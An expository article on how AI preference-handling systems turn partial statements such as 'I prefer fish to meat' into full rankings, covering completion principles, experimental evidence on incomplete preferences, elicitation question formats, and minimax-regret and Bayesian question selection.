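# Partial Preference Statements and How AI Systems Complete Them into Full Rankings

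## What a full preference ordering is and what it means to complete a partial one

A preference ordering ranks a person's options from best to worst. Any program that chooses on someone's behalf, such as a shopping site or a travel planner, needs at least part of one. People rarely state the whole ordering. They make short remarks, such as "I prefer fish to meat" or "red wine if there's meat", which apply to many options at once but leave other comparisons open. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built languages for recording such remarks and rules for turning them into an ordering of every option. A rule that picks one full ordering from the many that fit what the person said is a completion principle.

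Meals are the traditional example in this field, as Goldsmith, Mattei and Sloan observe in *Who is Watching You Eat?* (2014). Suppose a restaurant sells a set menu. Each diner chooses fish or meat as the dish, white or red wine to go with it, and cake or ice cream for dessert. Dish, wine and dessert are the attributes. A choice of all three is an outcome, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. These form 28 pairs, and a diner could rank the outcomes from best to worst, without ties, in 8! = 40,320 ways.

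### Better, equal, or neither

The formal theory starts from one relation, "at least as good as". It is a preference relation, or preorder, if it is reflexive (every menu is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if menu A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). Patel (2016), in *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems*, defines the other notions by the directions in which this relation holds.

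A diner strictly prefers fish, white wine and cake to meat, red wine and ice cream if she finds the first menu at least as good as the second, but not the second at least as good as the first. If she likes fish with white wine and doesn't care which dessert follows, she finds the cake and ice cream versions at least as good as each other, so she is indifferent between them. Fish with red wine and meat with white wine, both followed by cake, each include something she wants and something she doesn't. If she finds neither menu at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable.

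Indifference and incomparability can look alike from outside, since in both cases the diner names no winner, but they have different consequences. Indifference passes comparisons along: whatever beats one of two equally good menus must beat the other as well. Incomparability passes nothing along. (The symbols are a trap for anyone going on to the literature. Patel writes ∼ for incomparable, while Brafman and Domshlak, in *Preference Handling*, a tutorial on the field, write it for equally preferred.)

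A complete ordering has no incomparable pairs, though it may have ties. Eight menus have 40,320 strict rankings, but 545,835 complete orderings when ties are allowed.

A pair of options might lack a comparison for several reasons. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) distinguishes a person who is undecided from one who has decided but whose preferences have been only partly observed. It adds the case of a family or committee whose members disagree. The mathematics is the same in all three cases, but the meaning of a completion differs. When preferences are only partly observed, a completion is a guess about preferences the person already has, whereas for an undecided person it adds judgments they have never made.

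### How quickly the list grows

A patient diner could rank eight menus by answering 16 questions of the form "which of these two do you like better?" There are 40,320 possible strict rankings of eight menus, and each answer at best halves the number that remain. But each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of menus to rank.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Outcomes | Pairs | Comparisons an ideal sorting procedure needs |
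|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | about 8,770 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 550 billion | about 19.5 million |

At five seconds per answer, the ten-attribute case takes about twelve hours, assuming the person never tires, hesitates or contradicts an earlier answer. Ten attributes is not many for a camera or a flight.

### Partial is not the same as compact

The obvious solution is to use a compact description, meaning one that is short for what it describes. This is different from being partial, which means that a preference relation leaves some pairs uncompared. The ideal, according to *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018), is a description whose size is polynomial in the number of attributes, not in the number of outcomes.

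A compact description can specify a full ordering. If fish is worth 4 points, white wine 2, cake 1 and everything else zero, each of the eight menus gets a different total from 0 to 7, which settles all 28 pairs. Brafman and Domshlak point out that for n yes-or-no attributes, a sum of this kind needs 2n values, while a table listing every outcome needs 2ⁿ. For ten attributes, that is 20 values instead of 1,024.

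Despite this saving, adding up points cannot represent every ranking. White wine adds 2 points whatever the food is, so no set of scores fits a diner who wants white with fish and red with meat. Adding points in this way can produce only 96 of the 40,320 strict rankings of the menus.

A set of preferences can also be partial without being compact, such as a long list of comparisons between whole menus that omits some pairs. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, are usually both partial and compact. A CP-net is a graph showing which attributes affect the preference over which others, with a small table of preferences for each attribute, and it typically leaves some outcomes incomparable.

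### Szpilrajn's theorem

A partial order is a preference relation in which no two different outcomes tie, and a linear order is a strict ranking that includes every pair. A linear order that keeps every comparison in a partial order is called a linear extension of it. Szpilrajn (1930) proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* that every partial order has at least one linear extension.

A partial ordering of a finite set of menus can be completed one pair at a time. If the order does not compare menus x and y, we can put x above y. Transitivity then requires everything at or above x to go above everything at or below y. This could conflict with the existing order only if some menu at or below y already ranked at or above some menu at or above x. That is impossible, because y would then already have ranked above x. We can therefore repeat the step until every pair is compared. Infinite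 sets need more advanced tools, and *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) gives a brief proof that uses the compactness theorem of logic to extend the finite result to sets of any size.

The result also holds when the original relation contains ties. Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof that any preorder extends to a complete one that keeps all its strict preferences. They also verify that a set of comparisons, even one that is not transitive, has a completion if and only if no cycle of comparisons contains a strict preference. For example, if a diner prefers menu A to B, B to C and C to A, her preferences have no completion unless she withdraws one of them.

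The finite proof would have worked just as well with y above x instead of x above y. The theorem shows that a full ranking exists but, as Rozen remarks in *Completions for Space of Preferences*, not how to construct one.

### Several orderings fit

Suppose the dessert is always cake, which leaves four menus. The diner ranks fish with white wine first and meat with red wine last, with fish with red and meat with white in between. She hasn't compared those two with each other.

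To count the rankings that fit, Rozen removes an outcome that has nothing above it, counts the rankings of what remains, and adds up these counts over every outcome that could have gone first. Here only fish with white can go first. Either fish with red or meat with white comes second, and each choice leaves one possible ranking, so two of the 24 strict rankings of four menus fit. A third complete ordering also fits, with the two middle menus tied. All three are completions under the definition that Nishimura and Ok use, which requires a completion to keep every strict preference and every indifference in the original but doesn't restrict it otherwise.

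Suppose the diner has the same views about the four ice cream menus but has never compared a cake menu with an ice cream one. Then 280 strict rankings of all eight menus fit her views, because each group of four can be ranked in two ways and the two groups can be interleaved in 70 ways. If she adds that she prefers cake to ice cream whenever dish and wine match, her comparisons and those that follow by transitivity cover 19 of the 28 pairs, and 48 rankings remain. If she also preferred fish with red wine and cake to meat with white wine and cake, 24 would remain.

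If the diner gives no further answers, choosing among the 48 rankings requires a rule that goes beyond what she has said, called a completion principle. The simplest one treats every open pair as a tie. This works for the four cake menus but fails for the full set of eight, because fish with red wine and ice cream is incomparable to meat with white wine, whether the meat menu includes cake or ice cream. If the fish menu tied with both meat menus, they would have to tie with each other, but the diner has said that she prefers the one with cake.

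Nishimura and Ok propose choosing the complete ordering that changes her choices least. For every possible shortlist of outcomes, they find the set of outcomes with nothing better on the list, once under the partial relation and once under the candidate ordering. They count the outcomes that appear in only one of the two sets, then add up the counts across all shortlists. For the four cake menus, tying the two middle menus scores 0. Ranking either one above the other scores 2, because it rules out an acceptable menu on each of the two shortlists that contain both middle menus but not fish with white.

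For the eight menus and the three preferences above, that result reduces to counting: a menu ranks higher the more it has of fish, white wine and cake, and menus with equal counts tie. This is reasonable if there is no reason to treat the attributes differently. But it ranks meat with white wine and cake (two favoured features) above fish with red wine and ice cream (one), and a diner who cares most about fish would disagree. The scores of 4, 2 and 1 reverse that pair, and both orderings are consistent with the three stated preferences.

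The problem is clearest when she has stated no preferences. All 545,835 complete orderings are then completions, and the one closest to her empty set of comparisons ranks every menu equally.

### Where the work came from, and its steps

The logic of preference began in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) as the usual starting point. Halldén added symbols for "better" and "equally as good as" to ordinary logic, along with principles for them. Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) is the source of the "all other things being equal" reading, on which a preference compares only situations that agree in every other respect. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy note in *Everything Else Being Equal* (2008) that this reading returned in computer science in the 1990s, when AI researchers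 were looking for compact languages that ordinary users could manage. That work led to CP-nets, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues set out at length in 2004. More recently, *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) treats statements that compare two partial descriptions and name which of the remaining attributes have to match.

Authors divide the process differently. *Working with Preferences* (Kaci, 2011), for example, describes a "life cycle" of acquiring, modelling, representing and reasoning with preferences. A simpler division is enough to follow a remark through to a decision: ask, interpret, complete and use.

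Asking the diner yields a statement such as "I prefer fish to meat". Interpreting it means deciding which comparisons between whole menus it covers. Of the 28 pairs of menus, 16 set a fish menu against a meat menu, and she may have meant all 16 or only the four in which both menus have the same wine and dessert. Completing the ordering means filling in the pairs that her statements, once interpreted, leave open.

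How much the choice of completion principle matters depends on what the ranking is used for. If the diner prefers fish, white wine and cake, other things being equal, the menu with all three comes first in every one of the 48 rankings, so a waiter who only has to bring her favourite doesn't need a completion principle. If the kitchen runs out of that menu, three others could come next: fish with white wine and ice cream, fish with red wine and cake, and meat with white wine and cake. Counting favoured features leaves those three tied, while the 4-2-1 scores rank fish with white wine and ice cream highest among them.

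## Why people cannot state a full ordering

A diner who prefers fish, white wine and cake, other things being equal, leaves open 48 possible rankings of the eight menus. Her reason for not saying more affects what a completed ranking means, even if a program could fill in the missing comparisons the same way in every case. She may know how she would rank all eight menus but not want to list them. She may have no view on some pairs until a waiter asks, and then form one that depends on how he words the question. Or she may still find neither of two menus better after long thought, without finding them equally good.

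AI papers often conflate these reasons. Kaci (2012), in *A Postulate-Based Analysis of Comparative Preference Statements*, writes that "due to their cognitive limitation, individuals are generally not willing" to compare every pair of outcomes. This attributes unwillingness, which is a decision, to a limitation people can't help. In *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*, da Silva Neves and Kaci say that there are too many outcomes or that the user "is not willing to state" a preference on each pair. The wording of both reasons suggests that she has a preference to state. Sauro (2017) is more careful in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, listing missing information, wavering desires and groups that disagree, and treating sheer volume as a separate problem that would remain "even if a user had no indecisions".

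### Too long to report

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, complained that economists assumed a person with "a well-organized and stable system of preferences, and a skill in computation" (quoted in Sauro). He doubted that people have either. His alternative, bounded rationality, starts from the limits on what people know and can work out. People often take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, and Simon called this satisficing. A diner who satisfices reads down the list of menus until she reaches an acceptable one, and never has to rank the others.

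Memory is one of those limits. George Miller's 1956 paper estimated that a person can hold about seven items in mind, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four. Comparing two flights that differ on ten attributes means weighing ten differences. People also have limited time. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) timed 138 people and found that they took about six seconds to choose between two pairs of gift cards, which are simpler than flights. Ranking every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes would take thousands of such comparisons.

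People cope by considering only some of the available information. *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) summarises the account in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993), in which people choose among several decision strategies by weighing each one's accuracy against the effort it takes. With weighted adding, a person scores each option on each attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's importance, and adds up the results for each option. With elimination by aspects, she rejects every option that falls short on the most important attribute, then moves on to the next attribute until only one option remains. When Payne asked people in 1976 to choose an apartment, they tended to compare two apartments in full, but with a longer list they began by eliminating some on a few features.

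A person's strategy for comparing options can change her choice. Suppose fish is worth 3 points to the diner, white wine 2 and cake 2, and only two menus are left: fish with red wine and ice cream (3 points), and meat with white wine and cake (4 points). She takes the meat menu if she adds up the points, but the fish menu if she eliminates options one feature at a time, starting with the dish. If she eliminates, a program that assumes she added up the points would wrongly infer from her choice of fish that it matters more to her than white wine and cake together. Carenini and Poole therefore say that a program should identify a person's strategy before it infers anything from her choices.

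If people don't state a full ordering only because it takes too much effort, a completion is a guess about an ordering that already exists, and it can be right or wrong. We can check it by asking the person about a pair that the program filled in. Asking more or better questions should also bring the guess closer to the truth.

But effort can't be the whole problem, because people are inconsistent about short lists too. Gerasimou's subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four items, all drawn from the same six pairs of gift cards. Six items require only 15 comparisons, so at six seconds each a person could make them all in a minute and a half. Yet on average Gerasimou had to remove almost 11 of a person's 50 choices before the rest fitted any complete ordering, even with ties allowed. Simulated people who chose at random needed at least 25 removed, so the subjects weren't just choosing at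 random. The test is strict, though, because subjects could tick several items on each menu, and someone who ticked only one of two equally good items could count as inconsistent.

### Formed by the question

People can give conflicting answers even about a short list if their answers depend on how someone asks. Slovic writes in *The construction of preference* that people's preferences are "often constructed--not merely revealed--in the process of elicitation". Slovic's evidence is that methods of asking that should give the same ranking often give different ones. The principle that they should agree is called procedure invariance, and a systematic failure of it is called a preference reversal.

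Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the classic case of preference reversal in 1971. They paired a bet that offered a good chance of a modest prize with a long shot at a larger one. In an invented example, a 90% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of £90 are both worth £9 on average. When asked to choose, people often take the safer bet, but when asked to price each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot, which reverses their ranking. Economists took notice after Grether and Plott wrote about the effect in 1979. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reports that some sceptics blamed the design of the studies but eventually accepted the effect. Researchers agree that reversals happen but still argue about the cause.

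Reversals also occur outside gambling. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which one programme would clean up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between the two, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which one figure is missing and the person fills in the value that would make the two options equally good. Someone who says that the partial clean-up would have to cost less than $250,000 to be as good as the complete one prefers the complete one. By this measure, only 12% preferred the complete clean-up. Each person saw only one version of the question, so the study did not show any individual reversing a preference. But if the two groups were alike, at least 36 in every 100 people would have ranked the programmes differently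 under the other method.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, ran three studies with 500 participants in total. Lay people judged the ethics of pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. Effectiveness counted for more when they matched the treatments than when they chose between them or rated them. In the second study the same people used the different methods, so the result doesn't depend on comparing separate groups. Effectiveness also counted for more when people saw both treatments together than when they saw one after the other.

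People can have a complete ordering and still choose inconsistently. Tversky observed in 1969 that people who face the same choice several times often give different answers, even when their tastes haven't changed. A modeller can treat those differences as random errors around a fixed ordering. Preference reversals are harder to treat as random errors, because researchers can predict their direction from the form of the question.

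The review *Values and preferences* points out that "constructed" is ambiguous. It can mean that a preference changes with the context, or that a person works it out at the time of choosing. A diner who has never compared two menus may work out her answer on the spot from settled tastes, and give the same answer however the waiter asks. A completion could still predict her answer correctly. Completion becomes a problem when the answer changes with the way the question is asked, as it does in the reversal experiments.

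Carenini and Poole drew out the consequences for AI in an argument they called preliminary and did not test. They argued that a shop that wants to predict what customers will buy should ask its questions in conditions as close as possible to those of the real purchase, biases included. An adviser who wants to help someone decide well should help her build her preferences carefully. Payne, Bettman and David Schkade had proposed a "building code" for this. For example, because people tend to avoid trade-offs, an adviser might show a person what weights her answers imply and let her reconsider.

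A program with a short questionnaire might ask a user three questions, find other users who answered similarly, and borrow the rest of her ordering from them. Carenini and Poole accept that this could predict her behaviour well, and could even produce the same ordering as a full interview. But she would not have thought through the comparisons herself, so she might not understand or accept the program's advice. Carenini and Poole suggest that detailed explanations could make up for some of the missing questions.

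Asking a person why she prefers an option, and not only which one she prefers, can change the attributes she uses to describe her tastes. Carenini and Poole borrow a rule of thumb from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney: if a person's preference over one attribute depends on another, she has probably left out something she cares about. A diner who wants white wine with fish and red with meat may not care about colour at all, only that the wine suits the food. Once "the wine suits the dish" replaces "the wine is white" as an attribute, a simple sum of points can represent her preferences, which was impossible when the attribute was colour.

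If people form preferences as they answer questions, the way a program asks partly determines the full ranking it produces. Two programs could produce different rankings that each fit everything a diner told them, because one asked her to choose between dishes and the other asked what she would pay for each. If a program filled in the order of two dishes, asking her to confirm it would be a weaker check than if her preferences already existed, because the question would also affect her answer.

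### No comparison to report

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms underlie modern utility theory, assumed that people can compare any two options. But in a passage that Sauro quotes, they allowed that someone might be unable either to name a favourite or to call the options equally desirable. They wrote that it is "a question of fact" how real this possibility is.

A forced choice can't show whether someone likes two options equally or is unable to compare them, because it produces an answer in both cases. Sauro imagines a restaurant with two dishes, pipi cruschi and stigghiola, that the diner knows nothing about. Asked whether she likes them equally, she will say that she can't know. But if she is starving, she won't mind tossing a coin, and neither would someone who did like them equally. To tell these two people apart, an experimenter has to let them do something other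 than choose.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments at St Andrews in which some people could put off a decision for a fee. They showed each person all 26 menus of two to five headsets that can be made from a set of five. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". One person in four won a headset from a menu drawn at random. A winner who had deferred on that menu then had to choose, and paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. Switching from an earlier choice cost more, £4 or £6.

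About a third of the 154 people who could defer did so at least once, and those who did deferred about half of their decisions. Of all 154, 71% made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 57% of the 128 people who had to choose. Part of that gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After a correction for consistency that could arise by chance, the figures are 61% and 57%. The difference was much larger among people who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire, of whom 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they couldn't. For decisive people, the figures were 72% and 70%.

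Menu size, from two headsets to five, had no detectable effect on how often people deferred, which counts against effort as the reason, at least for menus this small. Missing information is another possible reason. Amartya Sen distinguished "tentative" gaps, which come from limited information, from "assertive" ones, which come from conflicts between values that the person hasn't resolved. People may have deferred to get more information in the first experiment, where they could try the headsets before their final choice, but they deferred about as much in the second, where they couldn't.

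Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that deferral alone still cannot identify a gap. In the first experiment, 58 people paid to put off a decision even when the menu had only one headset and there was nothing to compare. The researchers excluded them, which left 86 people in that group. They then compared two models of those who deferred. One assumes a complete ordering. The other assumes an incomplete ordering and has the person choose only when some headset is at least as good as all the others. The incomplete model fitted better for 81% of them, but the comparison favoured it from the start because a complete ordering can't account for any deferral.

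People who had to choose may also have filled some gaps in their preferences during the experiment. Their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although they had learned nothing new about the headsets.

Another approach is to let people choose more than one item. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), a version of Gerasimou's gift-card study with a second treatment, 282 people ticked as many items as they liked on each menu. About half could also defer at a small cost. Anyone who ticked everything received an item at random, so people had a reason not to tick an item they thought worse. Suppose a person ticks both A and B when she sees those two, and only A when she sees A and C. If A and B are equally good to her, B must be better than C. But if she ticks both B and C, she wasn't indifferent between A and B, and more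 likely couldn't compare them.

A complete ordering best matched the choices of 35% of these people, and a model with incomplete preferences best matched those of 21%. Most of the rest fitted neither model well, though about 10% of the whole sample seemed either to settle for anything good enough or to like leaving the choice to chance. These figures depend on which models a researcher allows. When Gerasimou tested only complete orderings on 138 people who could not defer choosing, 72% passed, though a person needed only 35 of 50 choices to fit in order to pass.

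Most other experiments use bets. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) found that about 40% of their subjects said they couldn't compare some bets, though they said so infrequently. When subjects had to choose in the same kind of question, they were less consistent and reversed their preferences more. Counting indirect signs of incompleteness as well, the study found at least some in up to 98% of subjects.

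Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, asked people to choose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds for the same prizes, or to leave the choice to a randomising device. As the known odds improved from one question to the next, someone who could compare every pair should have been indifferent at most once. About half of the subjects chose the device more than once, and Cettolin and Riedl argue that neither mistakes nor a loose sense of indifference explains this. Some people may enjoy randomising, so a follow-up experiment charged for it. About a third of those who had used the device repeatedly were always willing to pay, which suggests a taste for randomising. Half were never willing to pay, as one would expect if they had used the device because they couldn't decide.

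Other designs are less conclusive. Robin Cubitt and colleagues had people say whether they were sure that they preferred a bet to a given sum of money. This is the most direct way to ask, but subjects earned the same whether or not they honestly reported the range of sums about which they were unsure. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found that people randomised over a wide range of sums, but acknowledged that some theories with complete preferences predict the same behaviour. *Difficult Decisions* addresses that problem by working out the limits of what very general theories of complete preference can explain. Choices that departed from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty usually fell outside those limits too.

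Together, the experiments are good evidence that some people have real gaps in their preferences, but they don't support any single figure. The shares run from 21% to 98% because they measure different things, from a best-fitting model of all someone's choices to a single sign of hesitation. Whether someone has a gap also depends on how preference is defined. Cailloux and Destercke count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in presentation. By that standard, every reversal reveals a gap, and forming a preference is almost indistinguishable from lacking one. Other researchers keep preferences complete by defining them more narrowly, for instance as what a person chooses and not how she judges or prices the options. A travel site can't easily use such a narrow definition, because it doesn't control how its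 users will look at their options later.

If a person's preferences really contain no comparison between two options, a completion that ranks them adds a comparison, which can't be checked against the person's existing preferences. Burone and Decancq (2026) reach this conclusion about measures of well-being in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*. If people's preferences are incomplete, the measure gives each person a range instead of a single number. Any procedure that still ranks everyone "must resolve incomparability in a substantive way", so choosing a procedure is partly a choice of values.

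A program can also leave the ordering incomplete. Sauro points out that classical decision theory lets an agent choosing between options a and b take a, take b, or toss a coin. A program that acts for someone else can also go back and ask that person. To do so, it has to record "I can't compare these" separately from "I like them equally", and researchers often don't keep that information. Da Silva Neves and Kaci let their participants give either answer about pairs of menus, then discarded both from the analysis.

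Missing comparisons may not be the only obstacle to a full ordering. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices under uncertainty that violate both completeness and transitivity. The main families of models don't allow this combination, because each relaxes one requirement and keeps the other. Strict preferences that form a cycle can't be completed into a full ranking until the person gives one of them up.

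## What people are asked instead, and how the next question is chosen

A diner who can't rank eight menus can still answer smaller questions about them. Each type of question takes some effort to answer and shows which menu the diner prefers in only some of the 28 possible pairs.

### Forms of partial answer

"I prefer fish to meat" compares two values of one attribute. The diner can say it in a few seconds, and if she means "other things being equal", it ranks four pairs of menus. It doesn't show how much she cares about fish, so it can't determine which menu she prefers when the one with fish is worse in some other way. Three such statements, for fish, white wine and cake, leave 48 possible rankings.

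"Red wine if there's meat" is a conditional preference. Other things being equal, it ranks only two pairs of menus, and both menus in each pair have meat but differ in the wine. It doesn't rank wines served with fish. To state this preference, the diner also has to notice that her taste in wine depends on the dish. The number of statements she needs grows quickly when a preference depends on several things. If her choice of wine depended on five yes-or-no attributes, she would need 32 statements to describe it fully.

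She can also say which attribute matters more. The program can't tell from "The dish matters more to me than the wine" which dish she likes, but if it already knows that she prefers fish, white wine and cake, it can now rank fish with red wine above meat with white wine whenever the dessert is the same. That cuts the possible rankings from 48 to 14. If she adds that the wine matters more than the dessert, only two remain. They differ on whether she prefers fish with red wine and ice cream to meat with white wine and cake, that is, whether fish matters more to her than white wine and cake together. Five short statements have reduced 40,320 rankings to two. But the statements about importance are abstract, and the experiments on preference reversal showed that the weight people give an attribute can shift with how they are asked.

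People may phrase importance as if it were an ordinary preference. Patel's example is a student who prefers a university in London to one ranked in the top 20%, which compares a location with a rank. The diner might similarly say "I'd rather have fish than white wine". Taken literally, this puts menus that include fish and white wine together on both sides of the comparison. Patel therefore follows Halldén and von Wright in reading such a statement as a comparison of fish without white wine to white wine without fish.

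A goal, such as "something with fish, please", is probably the easiest answer to give, because she doesn't have to think about alternatives. It divides the menus into four that meet the goal and four that don't, but doesn't rank the menus within each group. If she asks for fish and cake and no available menu has both, her answer doesn't indicate which one she would rather give up.

The program can also show her two or three complete menus and ask which she likes best. Because she has compared whole outcomes, her answer needs no interpretation. It can also settle a pair that her general statements left open, such as the last one above. But she has to read every menu in full, and picking one out of three directly settles only two of the 28 pairs.

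In example critiquing, the program suggests an option and the person says what is wrong with it. If it offers fish with red wine and ice cream, the diner might reply "not with red wine". She only has to spot a fault, and the suggestion may remind her of a wish she hadn't mentioned or ranked. In a dialogue that Patel reproduces, a caller asked a Paris directory service for a restaurant in the west of the city serving something exotic but not too spicy. The operator listed four restaurants, none of them in the west. The caller chose the Hungarian one, then objected to its location. On learning that Paris had no other Hungarian restaurant, the caller asked for a Russian one, and the operator found one in the 15th arrondissement. The objection showed that location mattered more to the caller than the choice of cuisine, a comparison the operator had never asked about. Critiques are also incomplete,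 because people have no reason to comment on features that already suit them. "Not with red wine" also leaves open whether the diner would accept meat in order to get white.

With free text, the diner can describe what she wants in her own words, such as "something light, we have a long drive afterwards". She can raise considerations the menu doesn't list, but the program has to work out which dishes, wines and desserts count as light.

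Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured how long some of these forms took the same people. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Commenting freely, which combines free text with critiquing, took 6 minutes 16 seconds, and the comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. Comparing every pair of settings would have required 153 comparisons. Participants had done about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour, and at that pace the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

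On every measure of workload, participants rated pairwise comparisons as more burdensome than free comments. They also found commenting less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though commenting took longer. With only ten participants, small differences between commenting and the questionnaire mean little. The study also put pairwise comparison at a disadvantage by asking about every pair instead of choosing the most useful ones. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen pairs would tire these users too much, but they didn't test this.

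### What laptop buyers wrote

AI researchers have given comparative statements special attention partly because such statements seem natural. Patel calls them "intuitively similar" to the way people express preferences in ordinary language, and ran a crowd-sourcing study to see whether a program could collect them. Fifty-six contributors answered nine typed questions about buying a laptop, covering price, operating system, screen size, battery life, weight, storage, processor speed, graphics and anything else they wanted to specify. Patel identified 535 preference expressions and sorted them by form.

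| Form | Example | Share of expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A budget or a screen size | 33.6% |
| Other direct answer | "Not very", when asked whether portability was necessary | 33.1% |
| Statement of a wish | The laptop needs to have good speakers | 18.1% |
| Explicit comparison | Windows 8 rather than MacOS | 8.9% |
| Conditional | Less important to someone who owns an external hard drive | 5.2% |

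Only about 48 of the expressions were explicit comparisons, and about 28 were conditionals. Two-thirds were direct answers that make sense only with the question they answered.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. Three of the nine questions, such as "What would your budget be?", asked for an amount or a size, and people could answer another five with yes or no. None asked anyone to weigh one value against another. Only the question about operating systems named rival values, and the example of a comparison in the table looks like an answer to it.

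Patel also noticed that most of the preference verbs in the dialogues were verbs used in the questions, and concluded that the questions had influenced people's wording. The word counts are weak evidence for this, because they include the questions as well as the answers. "Necessary" and "particular" each occur 56 times, once per contributor, as we would expect if they appeared only in the questions.

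Patel had earlier found 206 preference expressions in 71 conversations with the French directory service. The laptop buyers produced 535 in fewer conversations, which Patel credits to the new method. But each buyer answered nine questions designed to draw out preferences, 504 in all, so they gave barely more than one preference per question.

The study can't show how often people would make comparisons unprompted, or if a program asked them to choose between two values. It does show that some questions don't reliably get comparisons. Still, a program can translate most answers into comparisons. If someone says yes to portability, for example, the program can record a preference for portable laptops over heavier ones. But the translation may add something the person didn't say. A budget of $800 could mean "no more than $800" or "around $800", and a $500 laptop would rank differently depending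 on which was meant. One contributor avoided a similar ambiguity by giving a range of 15 to 17 inches for the screen and adding, unprompted, that bigger was better. Patel recommends a follow-up question when an answer is ambiguous, but didn't include any in the experiment.

### Choosing questions by regret

The laptop buyers all answered the same nine questions. An adaptive program instead chooses each question based on the answers so far. Viappiani describes the general procedure in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*. The program assumes that the person has a utility function, which assigns a number to every option, and starts with some belief about what that function is. It asks a question, updates the belief, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule. Then it recommends the best option according to its current belief.

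Classic methods in decision analysis tried to measure the utility function precisely. Viappiani objects that their questions can be hard to answer and that the precision is often unnecessary.

One way to represent the belief is as a list of every utility function that fits the answers so far. For each function u on the list, the regret of recommending option x is the value of the best option minus the value of x:

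regret(x, u) = max over y of u(y) − u(x)

The maximum regret of an option x is its largest regret under any function still on the list. The minimax regret rule recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and that two functions, u and v, fit what the diner has said.

| Option | Value under u | Value under v | Regret under u | Regret under v | Maximum regret |
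|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The program recommends B because it can't be more than 3 points short of the best option, even though it isn't the best under either function. If the program can ask one more question, it might ask whether she prefers A or C. She will say A if u is right and C if v is right, and either way the program can recommend her favourite with no regret.

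Any pair of options would have worked equally well here, because u and v rank the three options in opposite orders. The choice of question matters more if a third function, w, also fits, with A worth 8, B worth 9 and C worth 3. The maximum regrets are still 7, 3 and 9. Suppose the program asks "A or B?" and she says B. That rules out only u, and the best recommendation is still B, with a maximum regret of 3. If the program asks "A or C?" instead and she says C, only v remains and the regret is zero. If she says A, u and w remain, and recommending A risks losing at most 1 point. "A or C?" is the better question because even its less helpful answer reduces the maximum regret from 3 to 1.

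The program can stop once the maximum regret is small enough for the person to accept. This limits how bad the recommendation can be, even if much of the ordering is still unknown. The limit holds only if the right function is on the list and a point is worth the same under every function.

The method also assumes that every answer is correct, so each answer permanently removes the functions that disagree with it. If u is right but the diner says C by mistake, the program removes u and recommends C with an apparent regret of zero, and she loses 9 points. This is a serious weakness, given how inconsistently people chose in the gift-card experiments. Viappiani names the inability to handle such errors as a limitation.

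### Choosing questions by expected value

A Bayesian program gives each utility function a probability instead of only keeping it or ruling it out. After each answer, it raises the probability of the functions that made that answer likely. It then recommends the option with the highest expected value. If u and v are equally probable, A has an expected value of 6, B of 6.5 and C of 5, so the program recommends B, as before. If u has a probability of 90%, the expected values are 9.2, 6.9 and 1.8, so it recommends A. Minimax regret would still recommend B, because it doesn't account for how unlikely v is.

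The program can use the same probabilities to calculate how much a question is worth. The expected value of information is how much the answer would raise the expected value of the best recommendation, averaged over the possible answers. If the two functions are equally likely, a question that settles which is right leads to a recommendation worth 10 half the time and 9 the other half, or 9.5 on average. Without the question, the best recommendation has an expected value of 6.5, so asking is worth 3 points. If u already has a probability of 90%, asking is worth only 0.7 points, and the program might reasonably skip the question.

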